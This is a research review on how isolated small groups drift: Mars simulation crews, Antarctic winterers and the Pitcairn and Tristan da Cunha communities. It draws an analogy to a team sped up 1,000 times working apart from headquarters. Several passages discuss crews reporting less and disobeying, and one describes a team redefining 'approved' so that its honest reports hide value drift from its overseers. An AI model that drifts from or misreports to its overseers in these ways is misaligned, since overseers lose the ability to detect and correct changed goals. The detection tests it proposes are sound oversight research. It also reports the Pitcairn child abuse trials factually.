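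### Simulated missions to Mars and the Moon

Researchers can't easily cut a real crew's contact with the ground, so they have studied volunteers in sealed habitats on Earth. The simulated Mars and SIRIUS missions below took place at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow, and the CHAPEA mission at NASA's centre in Houston.

| Simulation | Crew | Days | One-way communication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
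| Mars-105 (2009) | 6 men | 105 | None for 70 days, then 20 minutes |
| Mars-500 (2010–11) | 6 men | 520 | Varying, from day 54 to day 470 |
| SIRIUS-17 (2017) | 3 women, 3 men | 17 | 5 minutes |
| SIRIUS-19 (2019) | 3 women, 3 men | 120 | 5 minutes, from day 11 to day 108 |
| SIRIUS-21 (2021–22) | 6 people | 240 | Up to 5 minutes |
| CHAPEA 1 (2023–24) | 4 people | 378 | Mars-like |

Mars-105 tested what happens when a crew gets more independence. Kanas, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission*, followed the six men and 18 people who monitored them. For ten weeks the controllers planned the crew's work and spoke to them in real time. For the last five weeks the crew planned its own work and had to wait 40 minutes for an answer to a question. The crew met the mission's goals and reported better moods, except for the two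 Europeans, whose moods got worse. The controllers became more anxious and more confused about their roles. Because the independent phase came just before everyone went home, the improvement in mood may have had little to do with independence.

Kanas (2011), in *Increased Crewmember Autonomy during Long-duration Space Missions*, concluded from a series of such studies that high autonomy is generally safe and feasible. But he judged moods, relationships and results, and a crew could do well on all of these while its values changed. The delays were also short compared with those a fast team would face. For a team sped up 1,000 times, a reply that took one minute would arrive after 1,000 minutes of the team's time, twice the 500 minutes Kanas gives for a message to Neptune and back.

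For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014), Basner, Dinges and colleagues asked the six men in Mars-500 every week whether they had been in conflict with anyone. The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with each other. Two of them reported 85 percent of the conflicts, and the other four reported about seven between them in 17 months, so the totals don't show that the whole crew united against the ground. Before the mission, one of those two had scored lowest on a test of how much people distort their answers to look good, so the others may have had conflicts that they didn't admit to.

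Conflicts with the ground peaked in the month around the simulated landing and were about half as common after it as before. The drop could mean that relations improved or that the two sides were talking less. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) report in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* that the Mars-500 crew told the ground less about its needs and problems and made more decisions itself, which sometimes left controllers without the information they needed to help. When the link was slow or down, neither side could check what the other thought, so both began to act on assumptions, and both became less satisfied. A slow connection can therefore produce mistrust between people who still want the same things.

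Supolkina and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the SIRIUS missions. SIRIUS-17 was too short to show a trend, but the pattern was clear in SIRIUS-19. In the first ten days, when the crew could phone mission control without a delay, there were 320 calls lasting 11 hours in total. In the last ten days, again without a delay, there were 34 calls lasting 77 minutes in total. Calls were about a tenth as frequent, though they still averaged about two minutes. The crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week at the end, and the crew mentioned problems and made requests less often.

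Contact rose again in weeks nine and ten, when four of the crew simulated a Moon landing. The crew seem to have got in touch when they had something difficult to do. This fits the first explanation Supolkina and colleagues give for the earlier decline, which is that the crew had adapted and learned their job, and so needed less help. Supolkina and colleagues also consider mental exhaustion. New employees who aren't isolated also ask for less help after four months, and SIRIUS-19, like most of the Antarctic studies, had no comparison team living at home, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from isolation.

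Comparing SIRIUS-19 with SIRIUS-21, which lasted twice as long, can't fill this gap because both crews lived in isolation. *When people start getting real* also notes that the organizers changed some of the tasks and studies between missions. NASA's CHAPEA programme is adding longer missions. Its first crew came out in July 2024, and NASA scheduled a second 378-day mission to end in October 2026.

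### What happened to the crews' values

In *Personal values and crew compatibility*, Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011) gave the Mars-105 crew the same values questionnaire that the space station astronauts later answered. They also asked the men how much crew members differed on each of nine values, and how much tension those differences caused. The men answered before the mission, about once a month during it, and eight days afterwards.

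Sandal and colleagues looked for signs of groupthink, which should have led crew members to see each other as more alike and to blame less tension on their differences. Instead, the men came to see each other as, if anything, more different. They also attributed significantly more tension to differences in hedonism (pleasure), benevolence (concern for the people around them) and tradition, with a marked rise around the start of the last 35 days, when they had the most independence.

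The interviews suggest more ordinary reasons for the tension. Two men disliked the food and lost a lot of weight, and from about day 45 they got extra food that the others didn't. One of them recalled that the rest watched "with hungry eyes", so the two tried to eat separately. Later questionnaires showed more tension over hedonism and benevolence. The crew also quarreled about rules, and one man who cared about procedure complained that the commander neglected the cleaning and put entertainment before work. These disagreements may have mattered more once controllers stopped organizing the day. Even so, most of the crew found the last phase calmer, partly because the phone woke them from their afternoon naps less often.

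The men's own values also changed. Achievement, benevolence and universalism (concern for people in general) fell over time, with correlations of −0.89, −0.81 and −0.85. A correlation measures how steadily something changes, not how far, so a tiny fall in every questionnaire would give similar figures. With six measurements, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant, so the fall in benevolence is only just significant.

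It is hard to find a consistent pattern across crews:

- Sandal, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, report that benevolence fell in Mars-105, in Mars-500 and among twelve people on the space station. They also report that self-direction (independent thought and action) rose in both simulations. But the 2011 figures for Mars-105 show self-direction falling, though not significantly.
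- For Mars-500, Sandal, in *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, an early summary, reported that the crew saw each other as more alike over time and blamed less tension on most of their differences, the reverse of Mars-105. The later paper, *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, reported more tension over benevolence and concluded that the crew had probably become less cohesive. Both found that tradition became less important to the men.
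- Ma, Sandal and colleagues (2019), in *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation*, studied four Chinese volunteers over 180 days. Their benevolence rose, while universalism and power fell.

The Chinese result is the most interesting for a team that acts on behalf of others. Relative to their other values, the crew members came to care more about each other and less about people in general. If isolation generally had this effect, it would be a strong reason not to leave such a team alone for long. But the result comes from four people, and in Mars-105 both values fell.

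### What six people can show

A single crew of six can refute a universal claim. If groupthink theory implied that the members of every isolated crew come to see themselves as more alike, Mars-105 would be a counterexample. A single crew can also show that something is possible, such as calls to the ground falling to a tenth of their earlier frequency.

These missions can't show what usually happens. Crew members influence each other, so each mission counts as a single case when studying how crews change. Even if all five Moscow crews had changed in the same direction, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of that happening if each crew were equally likely to go either way. Within a crew of six, a before-and-after comparison can reliably detect an average shift only if it is at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, so it can miss larger shifts than the same comparison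 in a winter crew of twelve. One or two unhappy people can also dominate the results, as they did in Mars-500. All of these volunteers also knew that psychologists were watching them and that they could leave.

### Reporting less, disobeying and wanting different things

Suppose the eight people in the other building stop phoning headquarters. They may have learned to run the office themselves. If they also ignore an instruction to use the firm's usual supplier, they may know a cheaper one nearby. Neither shows that they have stopped caring whether juniors can speak frankly. They could also phone every day and follow every instruction while that value faded, and nobody at headquarters would find out until a situation arose that the instructions didn't cover. Headquarters therefore shouldn't take frequent reports and obedience as proof that nothing has changed.

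Most of the evidence that crews detach from mission control is about how much they tell it. The SIRIUS-19 crew told mission control less, probably because it needed less from it. The Skylab crew hid an illness to avoid trouble. In interviews after space station missions, Supolkina and colleagues found that crew members sometimes avoid calls, intentionally or not, because they find mission control's help patronizing.

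There is less evidence of disobedience, and the reported cases are mild. In Mars-105, one man recalled that the Russians sometimes did things their own way while the Europeans followed instructions "like blind". Another said that people like them can do a lot "as long as we know why", so he wanted reasons but wasn't rejecting the mission's goals. *Living on the edge* warns that detachment may lead a crew to resist decisions from the ground together, but none of the simulations above ended that way. The only direct evidence on whether crews and mission control want different things comes from questionnaires, and their results conflict.

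A better test would first give the same questionnaire to the crew, the controllers and a team that does the same work with the same communication delay but goes home at night. If only the crew's answers changed, isolation would be the likely cause. To see whether the change affects decisions, researchers could then give the crew twenty decisions on which the controllers have made a recommendation. The crew would know more about half of them, such as those involving the state of its own equipment, and both sides would have exactly the same information about the rest. A crew that overrules the controllers only where it knows more is using that knowledge. If it also overrules them when both sides have the same information, and keeps putting its own comfort ahead of the mission's research, its goals probably differ from theirs.

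The choices should also require the crew to give something up, because anyone can tick a box saying they care about humanity. After the mission, once crew members have rested and can talk to the controllers normally, they should make similar choices again, alone and in private. Irritation and the effects of a slow connection should have faded by then, but a real change in values should remain. Finally, researchers would need to repeat the study with perhaps a dozen crews. If most crews changed in the same direction, something about isolation or the work would be causing it. If they changed in different directions, drift would be a better explanation.

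## How quickly does speech change in small groups?

The best-measured rates of change in small groups are for speech, because speech is much easier to measure than a crew's values. Linguists can count the words that a language has replaced since Roman times, for example. The rates vary enormously. Two people can agree on a private name for something in minutes, while a language takes centuries to replace a tenth of its basic words.

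### Minutes: private names

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of Stanford students with a screen between them and gave each student the same twelve abstract figures. One student described the figures in order so that the other could arrange their own set to match. Each pair did this six times in about 25 minutes, with the figures in a new order each time.

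One director first described a figure as a person ice skating, "except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the sixth round called it "the ice skater". Across the eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of times they had to speak fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. Most of the drop came between the first and second rounds, and by the sixth the descriptions could hardly get shorter.

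The names became shorter because the listener had already accepted the longer versions. In an earlier experiment that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite, speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. So the shortening is mostly agreement rather than drift, although chance probably affects which name a pair ends up with. It can happen quickly because nobody had old names for the figures to give up. A team running 1,000 times faster would finish the whole session in a second and a half of calendar time.

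In *Interaction structure constrains the emergence of conventions in group communication* (Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024), directors described figures to between one and five listeners. Small groups whose members could respond freely converged most strongly on their own names for the figures, while larger groups with limited feedback struggled to do so.

In 2019, Limor Raviv and her colleagues gave groups of four or eight people a harder task, inventing a whole language to describe moving shapes. The larger groups reliably developed systematic grammars. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Community size matters when people create a new language*, the small groups differed a lot from each other, and some never developed a systematic grammar while others did very well. The drift models predict this variation, but it is evidence that small groups end up with different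 languages, not that their languages change faster.

*The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* proposes that larger groups may do better because they have more variants to choose from. In its experiment, people communicated by drawing. Members of eight-person groups played six games with each of their seven partners, and members of pairs played all 42 games with the same partner, so everyone had equal practice. Players in one of the larger groups at first drew a museum as a room with a painting, a building with a dinosaur in it, or two people looking at an exhibit, whereas a pair has at most two such ideas to start from.

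### Months: station jargon and a slight accent

Antarctic stations have plenty of their own slang. Americans at McMurdo call scientists "beakers" and fresh fruit and vegetables "freshies", and British winterers call fine, clear weather "dingle". Like other station customs, these words mostly come from earlier crews, so they are weak evidence of how quickly one crew would invent its own. They are also easy to drop, since a winterer can go back to saying "scientist" when talking to family.

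Accents are harder to adopt and drop. Harrington, Gubian and colleagues (2019), in *Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter*, studied 11 of the 26 people who wintered at a British station in 2018. Eight had grown up in England, five in the south and three in the north. The others were an American, a native German speaker and a native Icelandic speaker. The researchers recorded them in September 2017, when they had hardly met. A winterer then organised four more recordings between March and August, about six weeks apart. Each time, the participants read the same 29 words aloud in random order, each word five times.

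The researchers studied the vowels in "flow", "food" and "feud", and the final vowel in "coffee". They measured a resonance of the mouth whose frequency rises as the tongue moves forward. Only the vowel in "flow" shifted significantly for the group as a whole, and it moved towards the front of the mouth. The winterers' speech had slowed down, so hurried, careless speech is unlikely to explain the shift.

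The shift appeared in averages of acoustic measurements, but a visitor to the station wouldn't have heard a new accent. Harrington and colleagues did not play the recordings to listeners, and they describe the change as only the first stage of a common accent.

The winterers' accents also seem to have become more alike. Those whose vowels were furthest from the group's average at the start tended to move most towards it. The correlations between starting position and change were −0.82 for "food", −0.84 for "feud" and −0.70 for "flow", all statistically significant, and −0.65 for "coffee", which narrowly missed significance. Some of this apparent convergence must be a statistical artefact, because a speaker whose vowel happened to be unusual on the day of the first recording would probably sound more ordinary later even if her accent never changed. But day-to-day variation could explain the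 whole effect only if it accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the initial differences between speakers, which seems too much for a group with such mixed backgrounds.

Other problems are more serious. The German and American speakers strongly influenced the results, and the German speaker's English may have improved with practice. A researcher was present at the first recording and a fellow winterer ran the later ones, which could have made people speak differently. The researchers also recorded no comparison group at home. They pooled the four Antarctic recordings in their main analysis, so we can't tell whether the shift was complete by March or was still growing in August. LMU Munich's project plan, *Longitudinal analysis in adults*, included recordings after the winterers came home, but the 2019 paper reports none, so we don't know whether the shift lasted.

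### What the simulated winterers did

Harrington and colleagues also tried to predict the changes from the first recordings. They built a simulation with 11 agents, one for each winterer, and gave each agent up to five recorded examples of each of 28 words. In every exchange, one agent picked a word at random and produced a new example that resembled its stored ones. If the new example sounded more like the right vowel than any other, the agent that heard it stored it and then discarded its least typical example of that word. The researchers ran 5,000 exchanges, after which the vowels only fluctuated, and repeated the simulation 100 times.

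The simulation correctly predicted that the vowel in "flow" would move forward and that the one in "coffee" would hardly move. It also predicted the direction of individual speakers' changes better than chance. But it greatly overstated the size of the change, predicting large shifts in the vowels of "food" and "feud" that the real group didn't make.

One explanation is that the simulation represents a much longer stay, since nothing links its exchanges to days or months. Another may be that the agents have small memories. In 5,000 exchanges, each agent hears about 455 words, which a person might hear in a few minutes of conversation. But an agent remembers only 140 examples, so 455 new ones are enough to replace its entire memory three times over. A thirty-year-old has heard decades of English, so a winter of new voices adds little. We therefore can't assume that each conversation in a fast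 team changes its members as much as an exchange changes these agents.

The agents weren't influenced by who was popular or important, so the simulation's partial success suggests that accents can begin to converge without any social motive. The result doesn't rule such motives out, and Harrington and colleagues cite an analysis of accents on reality television, by Morgan Sonderegger and two colleagues, that suggests social factors matter even at this early stage.

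### Generations: how children make new dialects

Adults developed a barely measurable accent in a winter, but the children and grandchildren of settlers can develop one that everybody recognises. From 1840 onwards, large numbers of British settlers brought accents from all over the British Isles to New Zealand. According to the linguist Peter Trudgill, the adults dropped some of their rarest regional features so that others could understand them. Their children had no single local accent to learn, so they picked up different mixtures from the people around them. The next generation settled on one mixture, made up mostly of the most common pronunciations. The process took about fifty years.

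Trudgill thinks that imitation, especially between children, can explain the earliest stages, and that the settlers didn't need to want a New Zealand identity. Gareth Baxter and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model in 2009 and concluded that imitation alone was probably not enough. The arithmetic of random copying shows the difficulty. If 10,000 people were evenly split between two pronunciations, they would need about 14,000 copying rounds to agree, or 280 rounds a year for fifty years. Nobody relearns their accent 280 times a year. Settlers' children must have favoured the commoner pronunciations, or certain speakers, to agree so soon. (Small island settlements such as Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha also developed their own English.)

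Children matter so much because accents become less flexible with age. *Statistical field theory for dialectology* (2025) describes how linguists use this to study change when they can't follow a community for decades. They record people of different ages and treat a seventy-year-old's speech as a rough record of how teenagers spoke in her youth. Comparisons with older recordings support the method, though adults' speech still changes somewhat.

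Changes in word meaning seem to depend less on young people. In *Semantic Change in Adults is not Primarily a Generational Phenomenon* (2025), Kamath and colleagues examined almost 140 years of speeches in the US Congress. When a word took on a new meaning, older members usually adopted it within a few years of younger ones. A team of adults that never had children or recruits would therefore probably keep much of its accent and grammar, but its words could still change meaning.

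Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language, in little more than a decade. Before the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived among hearing people and used gestures that their families had made up. A school for deaf children opened in Managua in 1977, and the pupils began to combine their gestures into a shared system. Children who arrived in the 1980s learned this system from them and made its grammar more regular, for instance by using positions in space to show who did what to whom. The older signers mostly didn't adopt these refinements. The children had no shared language to begin with, so their case doesn't show how quickly a group diverges from an existing one. The school also kept growing, though *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* suggests that how the members of a community interact may matter at least as much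 as how many there are.

### Do small populations change faster?

If being small makes speech change faster, languages with few speakers should have changed more than their larger relatives. Researchers test this with pairs of sister languages, which are each other's closest relatives and have had the same time to change since they split. They compare the two languages' words for a couple of hundred basic meanings, such as "hand" and "water". If a language lacks a word that its sister shares with more distant relatives, the ancestor probably had that word and the language lost it. If a language has a word with no relatives anywhere in the family, it probably gained that word after the split. Using separate pairs also prevents researchers from counting one ancient change several times, once for each language that inherited it.

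In *Rate of language evolution is affected by population size* (2015), Bromham, Hua and colleagues compared ten pairs of Polynesian languages. The smaller populations lost words faster, as drift models would suggest, and the larger ones gained words faster, perhaps because they had more people to invent them. In 2018 Simon Greenhill, Bromham and others extended the test to 153 pairs in three language families, and most of the pattern disappeared.

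| Test | Languages | Words lost in smaller populations | Words gained in smaller populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromham and colleagues | 10 Polynesian pairs | More | Fewer |
| Greenhill and colleagues | 81 Austronesian pairs | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Greenhill and colleagues | 14 Indo-European pairs | More | No clear difference |
| Greenhill and colleagues | 58 Bantu pairs | No clear difference | No clear difference |

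Even the Indo-European result is fragile. It implies that a population one-tenth the size of another loses words about 24 percent faster, but in a second analysis the effect lost significance when the researchers removed one pair of languages, Upper and Lower Sorbian. The Bantu lists recorded only one word per meaning, so the Bantu test may have missed real losses.

Greenhill and colleagues used modern numbers of speakers, which can be badly misleading. Padilla-Iglesias, Gjesfjeld and Vinicius (2020), in *Geographical and social isolation drive the evolution of Austronesian languages*, point out that their source lists 2,000 speakers of Hawaiian, once one of the largest languages in the family. They instead used historical populations for 25 pairs of Austronesian languages, and accounted for warfare and distance from other cultures. Larger populations gained words faster and lost them slightly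 faster, yet the estimated effect of population size on total turnover was close to zero. These results are hard to reconcile, because turnover is gains plus losses and should rise if both do.

The newest test avoids some of these problems because the ancestor is Latin, which linguists know from texts. In *Adapting the AIS for geographic and phylogenetic research on language change*, Herce and Loporcaro (2026) used a 1920s survey of about 400 places in Italy and Switzerland. The Romance dialects had kept between 53 and 71 percent of the Latin words on the study's list, a loss of about 2 to 3 percent per century. Smaller places had replaced only slightly more words. Having 100,000 more inhabitants went with keeping about half a percentage point more of the Latin vocabulary. Population didn't predict how much the sounds had changed.

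So small populations may lose words somewhat faster in some language families, but there is no general rule that small groups' languages change faster. This fits the neutral theory, in which population size cancels out of the long-run rate of replacement. The smallest language in the 2018 data was Kilokaka, in Solomon Islands, with ten speakers. Since it split from its sister language, Cheke Holo, Kilokaka had gained 34 words and lost 23, while Cheke Holo, which has 10,800 speakers, had gained 94 and lost 61. But Kilokaka has ten speakers because it is dying out, and it must have had more for most of its history, so even this case doesn't show how ten people would change a language over centuries.

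### Isolation and the direction of change

The same tests give conflicting results on isolation. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues found that distance from other cultures was the strongest predictor of faster word turnover, while Herce and Loporcaro found that isolated places had changed less in both words and sounds. The results may differ because isolation cuts off different influences in different places. A mountain village in Italy gets many new words from neighbours who speak much the same language, and fewer arrive if the road is bad. An island hundreds of kilometres from the next culture has no such source of new words, and it also has nobody nearby to reinforce a word that its own speakers are forgetting.

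Both kinds of place can end up speaking differently from everyone else, the village because its speech stays the same while others' changes, and the island because its speech changes on its own. In *An inverse correlation between structural linguistic and human genetic diversity*, Graff, Ringen and colleagues (2026) compared regions worldwide, using low genetic diversity as a sign that a region's people had lived in relative isolation. Neighbouring languages in these regions tended to differ more in their grammar, sounds and word meanings than those in regions with more contact and migration. This is good evidence that isolation lets languages diverge, but it doesn't show how fast any of them changed.

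Small isolated languages might also tend to become more complex. *Macroevolutionary analysis of polysynthesis* (2025) studied languages in which one long word can say what takes a sentence in English. It found that this feature was more likely to occur in small, isolated languages and tended to disappear with contact. But *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages* compared two broader measures of grammatical complexity across the world's languages and found no evidence that social conditions strongly affected either, so any general drift towards complexity must be weak.

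### Why speech may be a poor guide to values

Harrington and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov, who thought that social judgement might play only a very minor part in the earliest sound changes. Social judgement is central to values, however. Private names are also easier to adopt than new values, because everyone benefits when both partners use the same name, such as "the ice skater", and nobody gives anything up.

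Values sometimes change faster than speech. The women at Bennington College changed their politics within a few years, at an age when accents have largely settled. The Amish have kept a separate dialect while many of their men moved from farms to factories. A team could therefore still sound like headquarters after its values had changed.

Changes in vocabulary can also make changes in values harder to detect. Suppose the eight colleagues in the other building promise to do nothing important without approval. At first, "approved" means headquarters has agreed. When headquarters is slow to reply, they start using the word for plans headquarters would surely accept, and later for plans that two of them have checked. They could then honestly report that everything they do is approved, and tick the same box on a questionnaire as on the first day. Headquarters would have to ask what they had done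 in particular cases to find out what had changed.

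## What Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha became over two centuries

The space simulations and Antarctic winters described so far each lasted less than a year and a half, which may be too short for values to change. Two remote island communities have lasted far longer. Mutineers and Polynesians settled Pitcairn, in the South Pacific, in 1790, and a soldier's family and two stonemasons settled Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, in 1817. In recent years Pitcairn has had fewer than 50 inhabitants and Tristan fewer than 250. Naval officers, missionaries and stranded travellers left dated descriptions of both places, so we can sometimes tell roughly how long a norm took to appear.

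### One man and a prayer book

Pitcairn's founding party was nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty*, six Polynesian men and 13 Polynesian women, according to *Christian and Ors v The Queen* (2006), a judgment by the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Britain's overseas territories. Some of the women had not come willingly. The mutineers divided the land among themselves and gave the Polynesian men none. In 1793 the Polynesian men killed five mutineers, and soon all six of them were dead too. One of the four remaining mutineers died drunk. Two of the others killed the third with an axe because they feared him, and one of the two later died of asthma. By the end of 1800 John Adams was the only man left, with the women and a growing number of children.

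Adams taught the children to read from the ship's Bible and prayer book and held regular prayers. For a generation, nearly everything they knew of British religion came from him. This is close to the drift model with a single teacher, in which a group of any size drifts like a group of two. If the man with the axe wound had survived instead of Adams, the children would probably have grown up with very different rules.

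According to the Supreme Court of Pitcairn Islands (2005), George Nobbs, one of three British sailors who had joined the community, wrote down its first laws in 1829. The penalty for sex outside marriage was a whipping for both people, who then had to marry. In 1831 the islanders moved to Tahiti, but about eleven of them died of disease and the rest went home within six months. A historian whom the court cites says Tahitian sexual customs had appalled them. Most of their mothers or grandmothers were Tahitian, so in at most 41 years, less than two generations, the islanders' sexual norms had moved far from those of one of their two parent populations.

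Visitors kept changing the community after that. In the 1830s a stranger named Joshua Hill claimed to be the governor, deposed Nobbs and had the other two sailors flogged. He stayed in charge until the Royal Navy removed him. In 1838 a naval captain drafted a constitution that created an elected magistrate and gave women the vote, 80 years before any British woman could vote for Parliament.

In 1856 all 194 Pitcairn Islanders moved to Norfolk Island, which had more room, and by 1864 a few families had returned. In 1886 an American, John Tay, spent some weeks on Pitcairn and persuaded the islanders to become Seventh-day Adventists, Protestants who keep Saturday as the Sabbath. Most of their relatives on Norfolk stayed in other churches. The two communities had the same founders and the same history until 1856, so the founders can't explain this difference. The families who returned may have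 been unusually open to a new church, but Tay's visit is the simpler explanation.

Pitcairn's language, Pitkern, shows the founders' influence much more clearly. It mixes eighteenth-century English with Tahitian. "How are you?", for example, is "Whata way ye?" Linguists trace some of its Scots words to one mutineer and some Caribbean features to another, who was born on St Kitts. Pitkern must have existed by 1856, because the emigrants took it to Norfolk that year, and people there still speak a version of it. The islanders also spoke English to visitors, so they had developed their own language while keeping the one they shared with outsiders.

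### The sexual abuse trials

In 1999 a complaint to a visiting British police officer led to an investigation of sexual abuse on Pitcairn. Seven men stood trial there in 2004. The judges discharged one and found the other six guilty, partly on charges the men had admitted. The offences, committed between 1964 and 1999, were rape, indecent assault and incest. Nearly all the victims were girls under 16, and a few were ten or younger. The six were about a third of the island's men. The Privy Council dismissed their appeals in 2006.

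Some people argued that the men had followed a local norm. The Los Angeles Times' *5 Men of Pitcairn Found Guilty* reported that many islanders thought Britain had misunderstood a Polynesian society. In 2000 the governor's legal adviser wrote of the "unbridled sexual licence of Pitcairn men over past generations", and the acting governor mentioned a suggestion that the offending was a "cultural trait". The island's laws give the claim some support. In 1965 the Island Council agreed to a maximum of 100 days in prison for sex with a girl aged 12 to 14. In 1997 the Council proposed raising the "level of consent" from 12 to 16, which suggests some islanders had come to think the law allowed sex at 12.

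Part of that gap came from change in Britain. The age of consent in England was 12 when the *Bounty* sailed, and Parliament raised it to 16 only in 1885. But Pitcairn's 1904 constitution had made it an offence to seduce a girl under 14, so the later figure had not simply survived from 1790. None of this bears on rape, which was a serious crime in England throughout.

The victims had not accepted any such norm. The Supreme Court of Pitcairn Islands found that girls had struggled, had been afraid, or had gone with a man only to avoid being hurt. Some of the men told them to keep quiet, and one told a girl that nobody would believe her. The men would have had little reason to demand secrecy if they had thought everyone accepted what they were doing. Two prominent islanders also testified that people on Pitcairn had always expected the authorities to prosecute rape. Their evidence carries less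 weight than the victims' because they had a reason to protect the island's reputation.

The men's lawyers argued that the English law on sexual offences had never been published on Pitcairn. The courts accepted this, and Lord Hope, one of the five Privy Council judges, found it troubling. But the courts concluded that islanders knew such conduct was criminal, even if they had never seen the Act, and the Privy Council noted that the men had never claimed otherwise.

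This is good evidence against the claim that Pitcairn as a whole had come to approve of the abuse, but it is also evidence that people tolerated it. Lord Hope thought it "scarcely credible" that the population was unaware. Only 90 people lived there in 1964, and 13 of them were girls under 16. Small groups are supposed to be good at correcting their members because everyone sees what everyone else does, and Pitcairn's court did often punish minor offences. Between 1920 and 1934 it convicted about 17 people a year in a population of no more than about 200. But the police officer was related to everybody, and the governor lived 3,000 miles away in New Zealand. Prosecutors also said that one of the convicted men, by then the mayor, had created the climate in which others thought they could offend with impunity. In such a small place, accusing a man like that meant accusing a relative or a neighbour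 whose help one's family might need.

The people supposed to supervise Pitcairn did not know what was happening there. On 6 November 1970 the British commissioner for Pitcairn praised its "splendid record of freedom from crime and civil litigation" in a letter to the magistrate. Three days later the Council called parents and children to a meeting after a complaint that an 11-year-old girl had been raped. The Council said it had no definite proof and could only issue a warning, and the pastor told parents to guard their daughters. In this case the written rules and the reports to the outside world had stayed respectable even though behaviour had deteriorated.

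We can't tell when the islanders began to tolerate the abuse. The earliest offence proved in court took place no earlier than September 1964, 174 years after the founding, but the investigators relied on living witnesses, so the abuse could have begun with that generation or long before it.

### Equality on Tristan da Cunha

In November 1817 a British garrison was preparing to leave Tristan da Cunha. William Glass, a Scottish corporal, wanted to stay with his wife and two children, and two English stonemasons wanted to stay too. The three men signed an agreement to share all stock, stores, profits, costs and work equally. To keep the peace, they also agreed that no member "shall assume any superiority whatever".

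One of the stonemasons sailed to the Cape in 1819 to sell the settlement's produce and never came back. The islanders later bought a schooner, but it was wrecked in 1823 and none of its crew returned either. A mild hierarchy had appeared by 1824, seven years after the promise that there would be none. Bad weather stranded the artist Augustus Earle on the island that year, and he found that people called Glass the "Governor" and that the oldest sailor, who steered the whaleboat, ranked next.

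Glass died in 1853. In 1856 and 1857 about 70 of the island's roughly 98 people left, including his widow and 24 of their children and grandchildren. The 28 who stayed had four surnames between them. Ten years later one of them, a Dutch sailor who called himself Peter Green, told a visiting British prince, "I am in no respect superior to the others". By then none of the men who signed the agreement was on the island. According to Peaceful Societies, the islanders had soon forgotten that the document existed, so they can't have kept the rule by rereading it, as the Hutterites' rescuers did with common property.

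The Norwegian sociologist Peter Munch spent the southern summer of 1937–38 on Tristan da Cunha with a scientific expedition. His *Sociology of Tristan da Cunha* described an "absolutely co-operative unit" of people who had descended from only eight men and seven women, held their land in common and had no real government. *Atomism and Social Integration* (Munch and Marske, 1981) explained how they could live this way without constant quarrels. Islanders felt no duty to the community as a body, but each had obligations to particular people, who had obligations to others. Nobody could launch a longboat alone, for instance, so a man who offended his neighbours risked having no crew. One islander told the researchers that the worst thing anyone could do on Tristan was to be unkind.

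Only part of the founding agreement survived. Munch's *Culture and Superculture in a Displaced Community* (1964) lists equality and the absence of government among the ideals that lasted, but not communal property. This seems to conflict with his earlier remark about land, unless families shared the pasture but had their own animals and houses. The equality also had limits. Peaceful Societies' *Tristan Islanders* describes strongly patriarchal families, harsh physical punishment of children, and a couple of reports of wife-beating in the 1930s.

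The same account says that nobody living can remember a fight between islanders. No abuse like that on Pitcairn has come to light on Tristan, but the commissioner's letter of 1970 shows that a small island's good reputation can be weak evidence. Munch's descriptions may also have influenced the islanders. According to Peaceful Societies, one researcher thinks that Munch's work improved their image of themselves. People who have read that their community is famously peaceful may try to live up to that reputation.

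### Two years in England

The islanders' way of life was tested hardest in October 1961, when a volcano erupted beside the village. The British government moved all 260 or so people to England, where they spent a cold winter in a former air force camp. They found jobs, opened credit accounts and wore modern clothes. Officials took this as a sign that the islanders would stay, and considered making the move permanent.

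The islanders wanted to go home. When nobody answered their petitions, they chose leaders, held a meeting and decided to pay for an advance party themselves. This was probably the first time they had organized as a group. In a secret ballot in 1962, the adults voted 148 to 5 to return, according to Time's *Tristan Da Cunha*. The government gave way, and by the end of 1963 most of them were home, where they went back to living without leaders.

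The vote was about where to live, though Munch read it as a victory for the island's values. People might want their own houses, work and graves back whatever they thought about equality, and a bad winter in a military camp had given the islanders another reason to leave England. The return to leaderless life is better evidence, because it shows that the islanders could adopt a different way of organizing when they needed one and drop it afterwards. They had also stayed together, so each of them still spent much of the day among people with the same habits.

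Gradual contact with the outside world changed the islanders more. A fishing company opened a factory on the island around 1950 and paid wages. At first the islanders sold little to each other and went on trading favours, but they have since grown used to money. They once refused alcohol even when visitors offered it, yet in 2015 the island advertised for an alcohol counsellor. They knew almost nothing of competitive games in 1961 but were keen on competitive sport by 2012.

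Their speech also came from a mixture of founders. The men came from Scotland, London, Hull, Sussex, the Netherlands and Denmark, and in 1827 a captain brought several women from St Helena, another British island in the South Atlantic. The linguist Daniel Schreier, who has studied Tristan's English on the island, thinks these women had a large influence on it, which makes sense because they raised most of the next generation. Islanders put an "h" in front of some vowels, so they call the British administrator the "Hadmin". Schreier found that the oldest people said "we was" and "they was" almost without exception, while some younger people, who had more contact with outsiders, had begun to say "were". A naval captain thought in 1852 that the islanders spoke like Englishmen, but by 1961 their dialect made them conspicuous in England. One captain's impression is rough evidence, but these dates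 suggest that the dialect took more than one generation to become obvious.

### How fast the norms changed

The table gives the earliest date by which each norm or habit was evidently in place, counting 25 years as a generation.

| Norm or habit | In place by | Time it took | Most likely main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitcairn: strict rules about sex | 1829–31 | At most 41 years, under 2 generations | Adams, then Nobbs |
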